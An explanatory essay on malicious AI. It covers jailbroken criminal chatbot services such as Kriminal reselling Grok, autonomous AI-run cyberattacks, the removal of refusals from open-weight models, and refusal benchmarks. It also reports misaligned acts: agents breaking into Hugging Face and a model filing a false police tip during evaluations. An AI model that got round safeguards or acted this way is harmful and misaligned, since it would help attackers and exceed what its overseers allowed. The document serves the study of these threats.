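# Malicious AI: whether well-intentioned systems can hold their own against systems built for harm, and what developers and societies can do

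## What malicious AI is, and what the dispute is about

Malicious AI is an artificial intelligence system whose maker, modifier or operator has given it a harmful objective or removed its trained refusals to help with harm. Harmful software and the criminal use of ordinary computers are old problems. The newer worry is about general-purpose models, which can write code, hold conversations, look for weaknesses in networks and explain laboratory work for whoever controls them. The companies that build the leading models put much effort into making them behave well, but it is much less clear how far that effort protects anyone once other people run comparable models without it.

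### How developers make a model and teach it to behave

A current AI model is a large network of simple calculating units, joined by connections of different strengths. These strengths are numbers called weights. A training program, not a person, sets them by feeding the model examples, measuring its errors and repeatedly adjusting the weights slightly to make the errors smaller. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides the work into stages. The largest is pre-training, in which the model processes billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a "base model", which has broad knowledge but no consistent way of behaving. It continues whatever text it is given and has not been trained to treat a request for a poison differently from a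 request for a soup, though the developer may have filtered some dangerous material out of the training data.

Good behaviour comes mostly from the next stage, post-training. Developers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, selected set of data to change how it behaves. They show it examples of good answers, then have it produce its own, rewarding those that people prefer and penalising the others. This teaches the model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. Because the refusals are learned and held in the same weights as everything else, further training can weaken them.

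Developers add filters around the model to block harmful requests and answers, and they watch accounts for signs of abuse. The term "safeguards" covers all measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm, including trained refusals. Developers can also connect a model to a web browser, a memory and tools for running programs. This makes it an agent, a system that takes a goal in ordinary language and works towards it through many steps with little supervision.

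Whoever holds a model's weights can run the model and change it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and gives customers access only through a service it can monitor, restrict or withdraw. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Researchers and smaller firms gain a lot from this, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges, but the developer cannot recall the model after release, its safeguards are easier to remove, and people can run it without monitoring. A stripped model is an open-weight model whose trained refusals have been removed. A frontier model, open or closed, is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date.

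### Malicious AI, misuse and misaligned AI

Kriminal.ai is a plain example of malicious AI, a subscription chatbot that its sellers advertise to cybercriminals with the promise of "no filters, no guardrails". Todd reports in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* that research by ThreatDown showed in August 2026 that the service was reselling access to Grok, a mainstream model, with its safeguards bypassed.

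Misuse is a person's use of an AI system, whatever its design, to cause harm. In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested whether AI systems could be misused. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that investigators posing as ordinary users obtained feasible attack plans from Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini in less than 12 hours each. The safeguards of all four reacted, but the investigators got past them every time. A usable plan may still give a real attacker little uplift, the term researchers use for what a model adds to what a person could achieve with ordinary public sources.

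Misaligned AI pursues aims that its developers did not intend, and no one wanted the harm it causes. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was taking a test that required it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police page, it filled in a form indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal.

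The main reason to keep these terms apart is that the problems they describe have different remedies. Better training reduces misalignment, and a company that monitors its accounts can catch some misuse. Neither does much about a system that a hostile owner runs on private machines. The categories do overlap. Kriminal.ai, for example, is a case of misuse from the viewpoint of Grok's developer, but its customers and their victims are dealing with a malicious system on open sale.

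### Three routes to a harmful system

Someone can build a harmful system from scratch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system this way at hundreds of millions of dollars. Few organisations have that much money, and outsiders may notice the chips, electricity and specialists such a project needs. A narrower tool, such as a program for one kind of fraud, costs far less.

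The second route is conversion, in which someone alters a well-behaved model, usually by further training, and so inherits the knowledge and skill that the original developer paid for. They need the model's weights, which they must either download or steal. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) already distinguished hacking an existing system from deliberately creating an unethical one.

An operator can also create a harmful system without changing any weights, by giving a compliant model harmful instructions and connecting it to suitable tools. The model and tools may be harmless in themselves. An agent that searches a company's software for flaws does the same work whether the company or an attacker is using it, and only the instructions and the use of the findings differ. This route needs the least skill. If the model is closed, it also gives the developer the best chance of noticing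 the misuse, because every request passes through the developer's computers.

### Yampolskiy's classification

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, made the first systematic attempt to classify the origins of dangerous AI. *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) lists two possible times at which a system became dangerous and four possible causes, which combine to give eight paths.

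| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | (a) Cyber weapons and robot soldiers; sabotage by an insider | (b) A safe system that hackers alter, or that users order to do harm |
| By mistake | (c) Bugs; goals at odds with human values | (d) Undetected flaws; commands that the system misreads |
| Environment | (e) A complete system from an unknown source, such as a signal from space | (f) A cosmic ray that flips a bit in the hardware |
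| Independently | (g) Aims that emerge while a system improves itself | (h) A superhuman system that discards its built-in friendliness |

Some of these paths are fanciful, and the two "on purpose" paths matter most. To illustrate path (b), Yampolskiy imagines a system built to reduce cancer cases. An intruder reverses one sign in the formula that defines its goal, and the system uses the same skill to maximise cancer cases instead.

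The paper's central claim is that AI made malevolent on purpose is the most dangerous kind and the hardest to defend against, because a designer who wants harm can include any flaw that might arise by accident, and can combine several. On this reasoning, every accidental danger has a deliberate counterpart that is at least as bad. Yampolskiy repeated the point a year later in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016).

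This is hard to fault as a statement about possible designs, but it is weaker as a forecast because it assumes that the designer can build such a system. An accidental flaw in the richest company's best system could easily do more damage than anything a criminal gang can make deliberately. Most people with harmful aims also want to stay in control of their tools; a fraudster has no use for a system that pursues its own goals. The better reason for thinking deliberate cases are harder is that the maker of a malicious system will hide it and resist attempts to repair it, whereas a developer who discovers an accidental flaw normally wants to fix it.

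Some writers had suggested that an early superintelligence with good aims might become a "singleton", a single agent powerful enough to prevent malevolent rivals from appearing. Yampolskiy allows that this might work but thinks it very likely to fail, since the malevolent system could come first and even a singleton would have practical limits. He adds that wars between AI systems could be extremely dangerous to the people living among them. He would make the purposeful creation of malevolent AI a crime, but recognizes that this would be awkward because lawmakers would have to distinguish malevolent AI from more effective military weapons.

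*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of published AI risks, used the classification as the starting point for its own scheme of causes. Its example of path (b) is a person who uses a language model to write fake news for political gain. That is misuse, but it falls in the same cell as the hacked cancer system, which is a conversion. The scheme therefore separates malice from accident well, but is less helpful to a defender deciding what to do about malice.

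### The case for studying malevolent systems

If deliberate malice is the worst case, researchers should study it, but in 2016 hardly any did. In *Unethical Research*, Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016) observed that hundreds of papers proposed ways to make a safe machine, but none, to their knowledge, dealt with the design of a malevolent one. They contrasted this with computer security, where researchers publish attacks as readily as defences, which keeps the two sides in some balance. In *Fighting malevolent AI*, a popular article in The Conversation, Yampolskiy compared studying malevolent AI to medical research, where scientists learn how diseases arise and spread in order to fight them.

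The paper lists eleven groups that might want such a system, among them militaries, governments, corporations, criminals, doomsday cults and AI safety researchers seeking funding. It gives only general guidance on how they would build one. A designer could produce a dangerous system by inverting much of the published safety advice. Secrecy and the absence of expert oversight would help the designer most, so Pistono and Yampolskiy regard closed source code as a danger. They concede that open code would let people without much technical skill turn a safe product into a malevolent one, and admit that they do not know how to prevent this. The argument over open-weight models has since been much the same.

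The comparison with computer security holds only in part. Publishing an attack on a web browser does good because the browser's maker can send a fix to most users within days. No one can send a fix to copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Pistono and Yampolskiy partly anticipated this problem. They withheld details that were useful to wrongdoers, not obvious and not quickly fixable. They also asked colleagues to publish solutions before problematic code, which works only for problems that have solutions.

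### The start of the policy debate

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) gave governments their first broad treatment of the subject. Twenty-six people from universities, think tanks and AI organisations wrote it, including Yampolskiy. The report left out superintelligence and covered only technology that existed or was plausible within five years. It distinguished malicious use from the unintended harm that AI safety research dealt with, and defined malicious use loosely as all practices intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society.

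Brundage and colleagues reasoned that AI systems can do some tasks more cheaply than people, and that an operator can copy them at will. In spear phishing, for example, a fraudster studies one victim and writes a message to fit. This works better than mass mailing but takes skilled labour, so attackers have had to choose between quality and quantity. Automation makes that trade-off less severe. Brundage and colleagues expected existing threats to grow in this way and new ones to appear, in digital security, physical security (through drones, for example) and politics (through surveillance and targeted propaganda). They asked policymakers to work closely with technical researchers, and asked researchers to take seriously that their work could serve harmful ends as well as good ones. They reached no conclusion on whether attackers or defenders would come out ahead in the long run.

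### Two questions in dispute

People who disagree about malicious AI are often answering different questions. Some are asking whether a harmful system can be as capable as a well-intentioned one, while others are asking whether it can do great damage even if it is less capable.

Pistono and Yampolskiy rely on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system can combine any level of intelligence with any goal. If that is right, a system with harmful goals can be as intelligent as any other. But training a leading system is expensive, which favors well-funded developers, most of whom want well-behaved products. Conversion weakens this advantage, as does distillation, the training of a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who obtained highly capable models with as few as 1,000 such examples. Even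 between equally able systems, conduct may matter. The strategy-stealing assumption is that a good agent can use any strategy a harmful agent uses to gain influence, and use it equally well. If some winning strategies require deceit or cruelty, the assumption fails and good aims are a handicap.

How much damage malicious AI does depends on the offence-defence balance, the relative advantage of attackers and defenders in a given domain. Brundage and colleagues expected rich and well-organised targets to protect themselves first, leaving small firms, poorer states and private individuals exposed. Even a mediocre system could do a lot of harm to these exposed targets. Eight years later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still called it uncertain whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI in cyberattacks. The damage also depends on how long defenders have to prepare between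 a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability, an interval called the adaptation buffer.

The two answers together determine what sort of protection makes sense. If harmful systems are always less capable and can therefore do little damage, responsible developers only need to stay ahead. If less capable systems can still do great damage, staying ahead only gives time to prepare. If harmful systems can catch up, protection has to come from outnumbering them, building better defences or controlling who gets the means to cause harm.

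Developers face these questions every time they finish a model, when they have to decide whether to publish the weights, what knowledge to leave out of training, who can use the strongest versions and how closely to monitor those users. Defenders, including software maintainers, banks, hospitals and health agencies, must decide which attacks to prepare for and how fast, usually with no say over what developers release. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) examines how mistakes by developers, model distributors and governments could contribute to a major AI-enabled terrorist attack.

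Governments must decide whether to restrict the release of some models, what to make a crime, and how much of the defence to pay for. Policy has not kept pace with the spread of open-source AI among malicious groups, according to *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, 2026). Restrictions achieve little once a model's weights are in circulation, but imposing them too early deprives defenders as well as attackers of useful models.

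## Identifying the harmful systems in use today

Deciding what to restrict requires knowing which harmful systems exist and what they have done, and a system's reputation is a poor guide to either. In April 2023 an anonymous user created ChaosGPT by giving the goal of destroying humanity to Auto-GPT, a free program that let OpenAI's GPT-4 pursue a goal through many steps. This malicious system looked up nuclear weapons and posted threats on Twitter, but it had no means of achieving its goal and harmed no one.

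It is often unclear whether the AI services that criminals sell one another are what the sellers claim. An advertisement proves little, because the sellers are anonymous and a cheated customer can hardly complain to the police. If investigators try a service and it writes malware, they know it works to some extent, but not which model is producing the answers. To identify the model, they need the service's code or records from the model's developer. A system that can write malware may never have hurt anyone, so evidence of harm has to come from the victims' side, in the form of stolen files or traces of a break-in.

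### Chatbots sold to criminals

WormGPT appeared in July 2023. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes it as one of the first widely known malicious language models sold commercially. Its creator claimed to have fine-tuned GPT-J, a small, freely available model, on malware and on templates for phishing, fake messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money. Security companies examined three newer services in the summer of 2026.

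| Service | What the seller claims | Price per month | What it runs on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luciferus | A proprietary model with 120 billion parameters | $22 to $75 | Possibly Qwen, an open-weight model |
| Kriminal | An independent service, not a jailbreak of another company's model | Free to $99 | Grok, through rented access |
| MessiahGPT | A model with no ethical constraints | From $8, after 50 free queries | Unknown |

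Sophos, a security company, spotted an advertisement for Luciferus, an uncensored AI service, on a hacking forum on 24 August. As Markovic reports in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (2026), its researchers could not confirm any of the seller's claims about performance or privacy, or that the model was new. They suspect, with low confidence, that the service runs on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. When they asked the cheapest version for a simple program to control someone else's computer remotely, it supplied source code and an explanation in Russian. They did not run the code, so they do not know how well it works. Sophos argues in *Devil's advocate?* that services of this kind lower the technical barrier to cybercrime.

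The evidence on Kriminal, described earlier as a reseller of Grok, is much better. It comes from ThreatDown, which SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026) identifies as the business security arm of Malwarebytes. ThreatDown's investigators found Grok named in the service's code as its main engine, and when they asked the chatbot which model it was, it answered Grok 4. Neither finding would be conclusive alone, since code can contain leftover references and chatbots are often wrong about their own identity, but Todd is right to treat the two together as the strongest part of the research. The code also lists Anthropic's Claude, which the chatbot did not confirm. ThreatDown concluded that Kriminal has no model or infrastructure of its own. Kriminal's operators advertise more than 2,300 active users, a figure from their own dashboard.

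Much less is known about MessiahGPT. The security company Trellix found it while monitoring criminal forums and described it in *Weaponized AI* (2026). The sellers offer help with ransomware, phishing kits and fraud, and Paubox adds that they take cryptocurrency without checking anyone's identity. The service was running when researchers tried it, but they could not establish which model it used, how it was trained or how well it performed. Press coverage adds little, because Cybersecurity Dive and Ticong's *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware* (2026) both rely on Trellix.

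Investigators have not shown that any of the three is a new model. Rapid7, another security company, believes that most criminal AI services package and resell access to existing models. Google reached a similar view in February 2026 after investigating Xanthorox, which its sellers described as a "bespoke, privacy preserving self-hosted AI" but which ran on several commercial products, including Google's Gemini. This is to be expected, because training a leading model is so expensive.

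Whether anyone can shut down a service depends on where it gets its model. Google disabled the accounts behind Xanthorox, and Grok's developer can do the same to Kriminal whenever it identifies the accounts. If Luciferus does run on a downloaded copy of Qwen, Alibaba has no account to disable.

### Attacks in which people did most of the work

Someone who gets malware from a chatbot still has to choose a victim, break in and find something worth stealing. Government hackers were using AI in a similarly limited way in early 2026. Google described Chinese and Iranian groups that used Gemini to debug code, explain tools and research weaknesses. One Chinese group used it several days a week, though Gemini refused to build the capabilities that broke Google's rules. Google disabled these groups' accounts and other assets. It had also seen criminals advertise autonomous agents but had no evidence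 of their use in real attacks.

In May 2026 Google reported a more serious case, in which it had caught an attacker with an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw) for a previously unknown flaw. Google believed that AI had helped to make the exploit. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks its discovery may have prevented that. Finding an unknown flaw has traditionally taken rare skill, so this case is better evidence of uplift than even a large number of phishing emails, although a person still had to organise the attack.

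Propagandists have also used AI mainly to save labour. In February Google found that they were using Gemini to research, write and translate, but that it had not given them any breakthrough in what they could do. By November, as Riley reports in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (2026), a commercial contractor was using Gemini to help build a platform designed to run more than 100,000 social media accounts. Nobody has yet seen a network of that size running on the platform.

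### Attacks that people directed and AI carried out

In November 2025 Anthropic reported what became the best-known early case of AI doing most of the work in an intrusion. It said that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and stepped in at a few points in each campaign, for example to approve the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. Anthropic noticed the activity in September 2025 and banned the accounts. Only a small number of the break-ins succeeded, and Claude sometimes hindered the attackers by reporting passwords that did not work.

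The percentage measures only Claude's share of the labour. People made the few remaining decisions, including the ones that made the operation espionage. Still, the figure shows that a small team could now attempt what used to need a large one.

Criminals were working in a similar way by September 2026. ITPro describes a thief who took over an organisation's cloud computing account and used a team of AI agents to plan, build and run a mass theft of passwords in less than six hours. The thief gave the agents only a simple prompt and prepared instructions.

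Some attackers adapt software written for penetration testing, in which a company pays experts to break into its systems and report the weaknesses. According to Riley, one intruder used CAIRN, a testing program that coordinates several agents, during an attack on the US aerospace sector. Another customised a similar program, PentAGI, and scanned organisations across Asia for weaknesses between late August and early October. In both cases, a person ran the attack and the AI automated particular steps. Because these programs have legitimate uses, investigators can infer little about whether someone is a criminal from finding one on their computer. They have to look at the targets and whether those targets agreed to be tested.

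### Attacks that ran without supervision

Google announced in November 2026 that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived". Two months earlier, it had not seen any fully autonomous attacks on real targets. The change came when its researchers discovered a system called exploit_agent on a server left exposed to the internet. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) presents the system as part of a wider move from simple prompting to autonomous teams of agents.

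A security update reveals where the flaw was. The AI system exploit_agent analyzed updates to popular web software to identify the flaws they fixed, wrote exploits for those flaws and tried them on computers that had not yet been updated. It used several models, including frontier models and models running on local machines. No person directed the individual steps, but someone had built or installed the system and given it access to the models. The victims were mostly French media, entertainment and education websites, which suggests that someone had also chosen the targets. One comment in the system's settings was in Russian, but this is weak evidence about the operator, who may have obtained the software from someone else.

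Google has good evidence that someone deployed an autonomous attack system, but rather little about how well it worked or how much damage it did. Google's researchers found stolen data on the server, but they also found more ordinary tools for guessing passwords and keeping control of hacked websites, so some of the thefts may not have involved exploit_agent. Matthews (2026) notes in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked. Some AI-written exploits failed, and autonomous tools often left traces that defenders could recognise.

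*BOSSAI*, published by the security company Acronis in November 2026, describes such an operation more fully. A single operator in Taiwan had assembled 12 AI agents with separate but overlapping roles. Some built and maintained the infrastructure, while others looked for weaknesses and attacked. They targeted hundreds of organisations in 11 countries, including banks, universities, military systems and emergency services. Acronis confirmed breaches at universities and emergency service providers, in which medical and personal data were stolen. It could not identify any goal beyond breaking into as many places as possible, presumably for money.

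The operator had a lot of trouble with the models. Commercial ones helped build the infrastructure but repeatedly refused to look for weaknesses or exploit them, and asked for proof that the work was legal. Chinese open-weight models also refused, and lectured the operator on cybercrime law. The operator was left with models stripped of their safeguards, which ran on the operator's own equipment and were less effective and short of computing power. They made frequent mistakes and produced more information than one person could easily handle. The operator had also told the agents not to ask for help, so when they judged a Honduran military base to be outside their task, they passed over it.

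Refusals did not protect everyone. On 25 September 2026, another hacker launched a group of agents that tried to break into more than 1,200 websites over the following weeks without further human work. They got into about 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere and the engine manufacturer Cummins. Security researchers discovered the campaign and told Reuters that it had used about $5,000 worth of DeepSeek and Claude Code. In *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, Forlini (2026) calculates that this was roughly $50 per successful breach. That figure excludes the hacker's time and any cost of preparing the agents, but even several times that amount would be cheap.

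The two campaigns suggest that safeguards on commercial models can make attacks considerably harder but do not reliably prevent them. The comparison is loose, since the attackers may have differed in skill and in what they asked of the models. The Acronis case at least shows that a person willing to attack universities and emergency services did not automatically get the best available AI to do it.

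An AI system can carry out an autonomous attack without its owner intending harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation, as the independent evaluator METR described in August. The agents were misaligned, but a victim could hardly have known that from the break-in alone.

### Systems that run on stolen access

Agents that run continuously use a lot of computing, and some criminals make other people pay for it. In *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (October 2026), Fadilpašić reported on a malicious agent that searched for language models left exposed online, in order to hijack them and run malware. The aim was to recruit other agents for cryptomining, the use of computers to earn cryptocurrency. "Skynet" is the machine that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films, but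 the name is not evidence of what the agent could do. Cryptomining on hacked computers is an old crime. The method of recruitment is more interesting, because each captured model could give the operator extra computing capacity at its owner's expense.

Others steal access to commercial models. Matthews reports that Google found criminals selling stolen access to paid AI services and running AI on companies' hijacked cloud accounts. Some victims faced more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a day, and the worst cases reached $1 million in total. In the same month as the "Skynet" report, attackers broke into accounts at OpenCode, an AI programming platform, and spent the users' money. Forlini reports that the attack affected 1.4% of users, with individual losses of up to $1,700. OpenCode's founder said that an autonomous model had been attacking the company's systems for 48 hours without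 a break.

Theft of this kind lets criminals use the strongest models even when they cannot afford them. It also makes attackers harder to trace, because the account used in an attack may belong to another victim.

### Why the record is incomplete

Most of these accounts come from companies that sell security products, including Acronis, Sophos, Trellix and Google. They have evidence that nobody else has, but also a commercial reason to make the threat sound new. Yet John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence team, told reporters that attackers were mostly exploiting known, unfixed flaws, only much faster and on a larger scale. The cases above support this modest claim better than the claim that a new era has arrived.

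These are also only the cases that somebody detected, often because the operator was careless. Google found exploit_agent on an exposed server, and Acronis was able to inspect the entire BOSSAI operation. A developer can monitor its own customers, as Anthropic did in 2025, but it can't see a model running on a private machine with its safeguards removed. More careful operators probably exist and may be more capable than the ones detected. Nobody knows how many there are, and we can't tell from detected cases what share of all attacks involves AI.

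It also cannot show how much the AI contributed to a successful attack. Long before 2026, ordinary hackers were stealing data from organisations that left known flaws unfixed. To measure the AI's contribution, investigators would need to know how many of the 100 companies breached that autumn would have escaped a hacker with conventional tools, and victims' records do not show this.

### Terrorist plots

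Tech Against Terrorism works against terrorist use of the internet and runs a benchmark of how readily AI models assist terrorists. By July 2026, it had recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI provided operational assistance. These involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths.

Those deaths do not show how much harm AI caused. The count includes plotters who asked a chatbot about something available in a library, and it might also include some who could not have acted without the chatbot. The cases need not involve malicious AI either, since a terrorist can misuse an ordinary chatbot. But the count is also likely to be too low, because arrests and prosecutions reflect conduct from months or years earlier and miss plots that never led to a charge.

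The terrorism researchers Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin argued in 2026 that generative AI can make terrorists more efficient but does not transform what they can do. In their view, many of the predicted threats come from imagining the worst case rather than from observing what terrorists do. They also point out that terrorists have generally preferred tools that are cheap, simple and easy to adapt.

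Tech Against Terrorism's director accepts nearly all of this but thinks it should make people more worried. A stripped model on a private computer is cheap and adaptable, and no company can monitor it or close the account. It may also encourage someone already drifting towards violence, through many small pieces of help over a long conversation. This reasonably answers the claim that terrorists avoid sophisticated technology, but it assumes that stripped models are reliable and easy to use. The operator in Taiwan, who had the skill to assemble 12 agents, found them weak and prone to error. Stripped models may improve as open-weight models do, and someone seeking advice needs much less from a model than someone trying to automate hundreds of break-ins. For now, the sceptics better describe what terrorists have demonstrably gained, but there have been enough incidents to show that some terrorists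 are already using AI seriously.

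## Testing how easily a well-behaved system turns harmful

The operator in Taiwan had to resort to stripped models and found them clumsy. Weak hardware may have been the cause, or stripped models may be clumsier in general. If a system's good behaviour is part of its ability, removing that behaviour also damages the ability, and converted systems will always be somewhat worse than the originals. If good behaviour is a separate layer, an attacker can remove it and keep all of the system's abilities.

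### A robot that changed sides with one line of code

The question is easiest to test on a machine simple enough to take apart. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) begins with an imaginary scene in which a person plays a shell game against a swindler, trying to guess which cup hides a ball. The person has a robot assistant, Walter, who can see the ball with X-ray vision. An ethical Walter points to the right cup.

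The two researchers, at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, staged this with two humanoid robots about 60 cm tall. Two marked spots on the floor served as buttons, one correct and one incorrect. One robot played the human, choosing a button without information about which was correct and walking towards it. The other robot, the assistant, had this information. About once a second, it evaluated five actions: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing at either button. For each action, it predicted where both robots would end up, assuming that the human would go wherever the assistant pointed.

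The program then scored each predicted outcome twice, once for the human and once for the robot, with the formula

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

where d is the player's final distance from the incorrect button. A player standing on that button scores about 0.08, and a player well away from it scores almost 1. A single function, q, turned these scores into a ranking. The robot took the action with the highest q, provided that the best and worst options differed by more than 0.2.

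All three experiments used the same program except for the line that defined q. In the ethical robot, q was the human's score. When the human headed for the wrong button, the robot waved its arms and pointed to the other one, and when the human headed for the right one, it did nothing. In the competitive robot, q was the robot's own score, so it headed for the correct button whatever the human was doing. In the aggressive robot, q was the negative of the human's score. It pointed to the wrong button when the human headed for the right one, and stood still when the human was making a mistake.

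A small invented example shows how much depends on q. The robot can choose between three actions, whose outcomes have these values for the human and the robot.

| Action | Human's outcome | Robot's outcome | q, ethical | q, competitive | q, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | −1 | +2 | −1 | −2 |
| B | −1 | +2 | −1 | +2 | +1 |
| C | −3 | 0 | −3 | 0 | +3 |

The ethical robot picks A, the competitive robot picks B, and the aggressive robot picks C. All three make the same predictions and differ only in how they rank the options. The aggressive robot chooses C, which earns it nothing, over B, which would earn it 2 points, because the human loses the most under C.

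The aggressive robot could mislead the human only because it could predict where the human was going and the human followed its advice. A helpful robot also depends on both. Vanderelst and Winfield concluded that people can always build an unethical robot by exploiting the intelligence an ethical one needs, and that law rather than engineering should prevent this.

Three experiments are not enough to support "always". The researchers put all of the robot's ethics in one place, which a designer need not do. Readers raised this objection in the comments on Winfield's blog post *The Dark side of Ethical Robots* (2016). One suggested several independent safety systems, each able to stop the motors. Another suggested calculating ethics and effectiveness together, so that reversing the sign would produce a robot with bad intentions and equally bad methods. Neither reader had built such a robot,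 but the objection is sound, because the experiments show that ethics can be separable but not that it has to be.

Winfield became more worried over time. In the August 2016 post, Winfield thought that the benefits of ethical robots far outweighed the risks, and that driverless cars might leave society no choice. Winfield proposed a secure server that would have to approve a robot's ethics before they could take effect, though this would not stop someone prepared to steal the server's keys. By February 2018, in Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, Winfield wrote of the same balance, "Now I'm not so sure". The article describes dishonest manufacturers, users or technicians who change a robot's ethical settings and, most seriously, hackers who take over a whole fleet of driverless cars. Any car can be hacked, but Winfield argued that explicit ethics are a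 convenient target because they gather a car's behaviour into a few rules.

### Whether intelligence and goals are independent

The robots illustrate Bostrom's orthogonality thesis on a small scale, since the same predictions served three different goals equally well. But the thesis only concerns which combinations of intelligence and goal are possible. It does not imply that all of them are equally easy to build, or that someone can switch an existing system from one goal to another without breaking it.

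In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) make a related assumption, that a system more capable than people could have any of a wide range of final goals. They also consider the objection that a trained system may have no single goal, only a large collection of habits that different situations trigger. They reply that such a system could still make plans and seek power. But it would contain no equivalent of q, so an attacker would have to change many habits at once and might ruin useful ones.

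A language model looks more like this than like Walter. Nobody writes its values as a line of code, and training stores its refusals in the same weights as its knowledge. *The AI Alignment Paradox*, an opinion column in Communications of the ACM, argues that a version of the sign change still works. To teach a model what is good, developers also have to teach it what is bad, and the more sharply the model separates the two, the easier it may be for someone to swap them. The column says that "more virtuous AI may be more easily made vicious", and the "may" is appropriate because it offers illustrations and some earlier research but does not compare well-aligned models with poorly aligned ones. There is much better evidence for its weaker claim, that people can reverse a model's behaviour without rebuilding the model.

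### What language models agree to do

Some of that evidence comes from the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, which Tech Against Terrorism launched in July 2026. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026), an article by the organization's director for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, distinguishes a model's capability from its disposition. Capability limits how much the model could help a terrorist, and disposition determines how much of that help it gives.

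The pilot covered 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed, and produced nearly 2,500 graded answers. Each prompt was a single question, and the testers did not follow up or try to get around refusals. They phrased requests in three ways: with an openly harmful purpose, with no stated harm, or as if from a researcher. They judged uplift by comparing the answers with what a competent person could find on the web in a similar time.

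About a third of the answers gave usable help beyond what a search would turn up. The models refused outright 57% of the time, and in a further 15% of cases they began with a refusal but then supplied the content anyway. When the testers kept the technical content the same and changed only the stated reason, from an openly harmful purpose to research, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. A model can reasonably consider why someone is asking, since researchers do need to study weapons and attacks. But it cannot check the reason, so an attacker loses nothing by giving a false one.

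The refusals were also uneven. According to Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), the models refused about 80% of requests concerning explosives but only about a third of those concerning knives, improvised chemical weapons or obtaining firearms. So wide a gap suggests that developers trained the models to refuse the requests they thought of first, rather than giving them a general aversion to helping killers.

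Two of the 27 models had their refusals removed and were offered for download by third parties. They complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Removing a model's refusals costs little compared with training the model. Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest in the pilot, but Falcon3's result holds only for unaltered copies.

The pilot is better evidence of models' willingness to help with misuse than of the danger they pose. It collected an average of about 90 answers per model, all in English, and covered 26 of some 150 kinds of misuse. Hadley regards the figures as a lower bound because real users would keep trying after a refusal. That is fair for compliance, but a model that agrees to everything may still give poor advice, and two stripped models are a small sample.

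### What a stripped model loses

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) compared Llama and Qwen models before and after their safeguards were removed, and found that some removal methods lowered the quality of answers while others did not. Removing the safeguards greatly increased the dangerous ability that larger models showed, so tests of an intact open-weight model understate what people can do with it after its release.

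Size may still give some protection. Hadley reports that stripping a model's safeguards becomes harder as models grow, and that the results at the largest scale are uncertain and often degraded. But researchers have already stripped Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion parameters. The largest models are also too big to run on a home computer. Hadley calls this a logistics barrier rather than a safety property, because one person with enough hardware could offer a stripped model to others as a paid service.

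Jailbreaking, which bypasses a model's safeguards without changing its weights, reduces performance less in more capable models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) measured average performance losses of 30 to 40% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and between 0 and 25% for the much stronger Opus 4.6, depending on the test.

Tests of ability can miss subtler changes. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, looked for them by giving a harmless task to two open-weight models, one from Google's Gemma family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family, and to a version of each with its refusals removed. Every week for 18 weeks, each of the four models predicted whether each of 60 Polish shares would rise or fall. With five attempts at each prediction, they made 21,600 decisions in total. No model refused any of them, so removing refusals should have made no difference.

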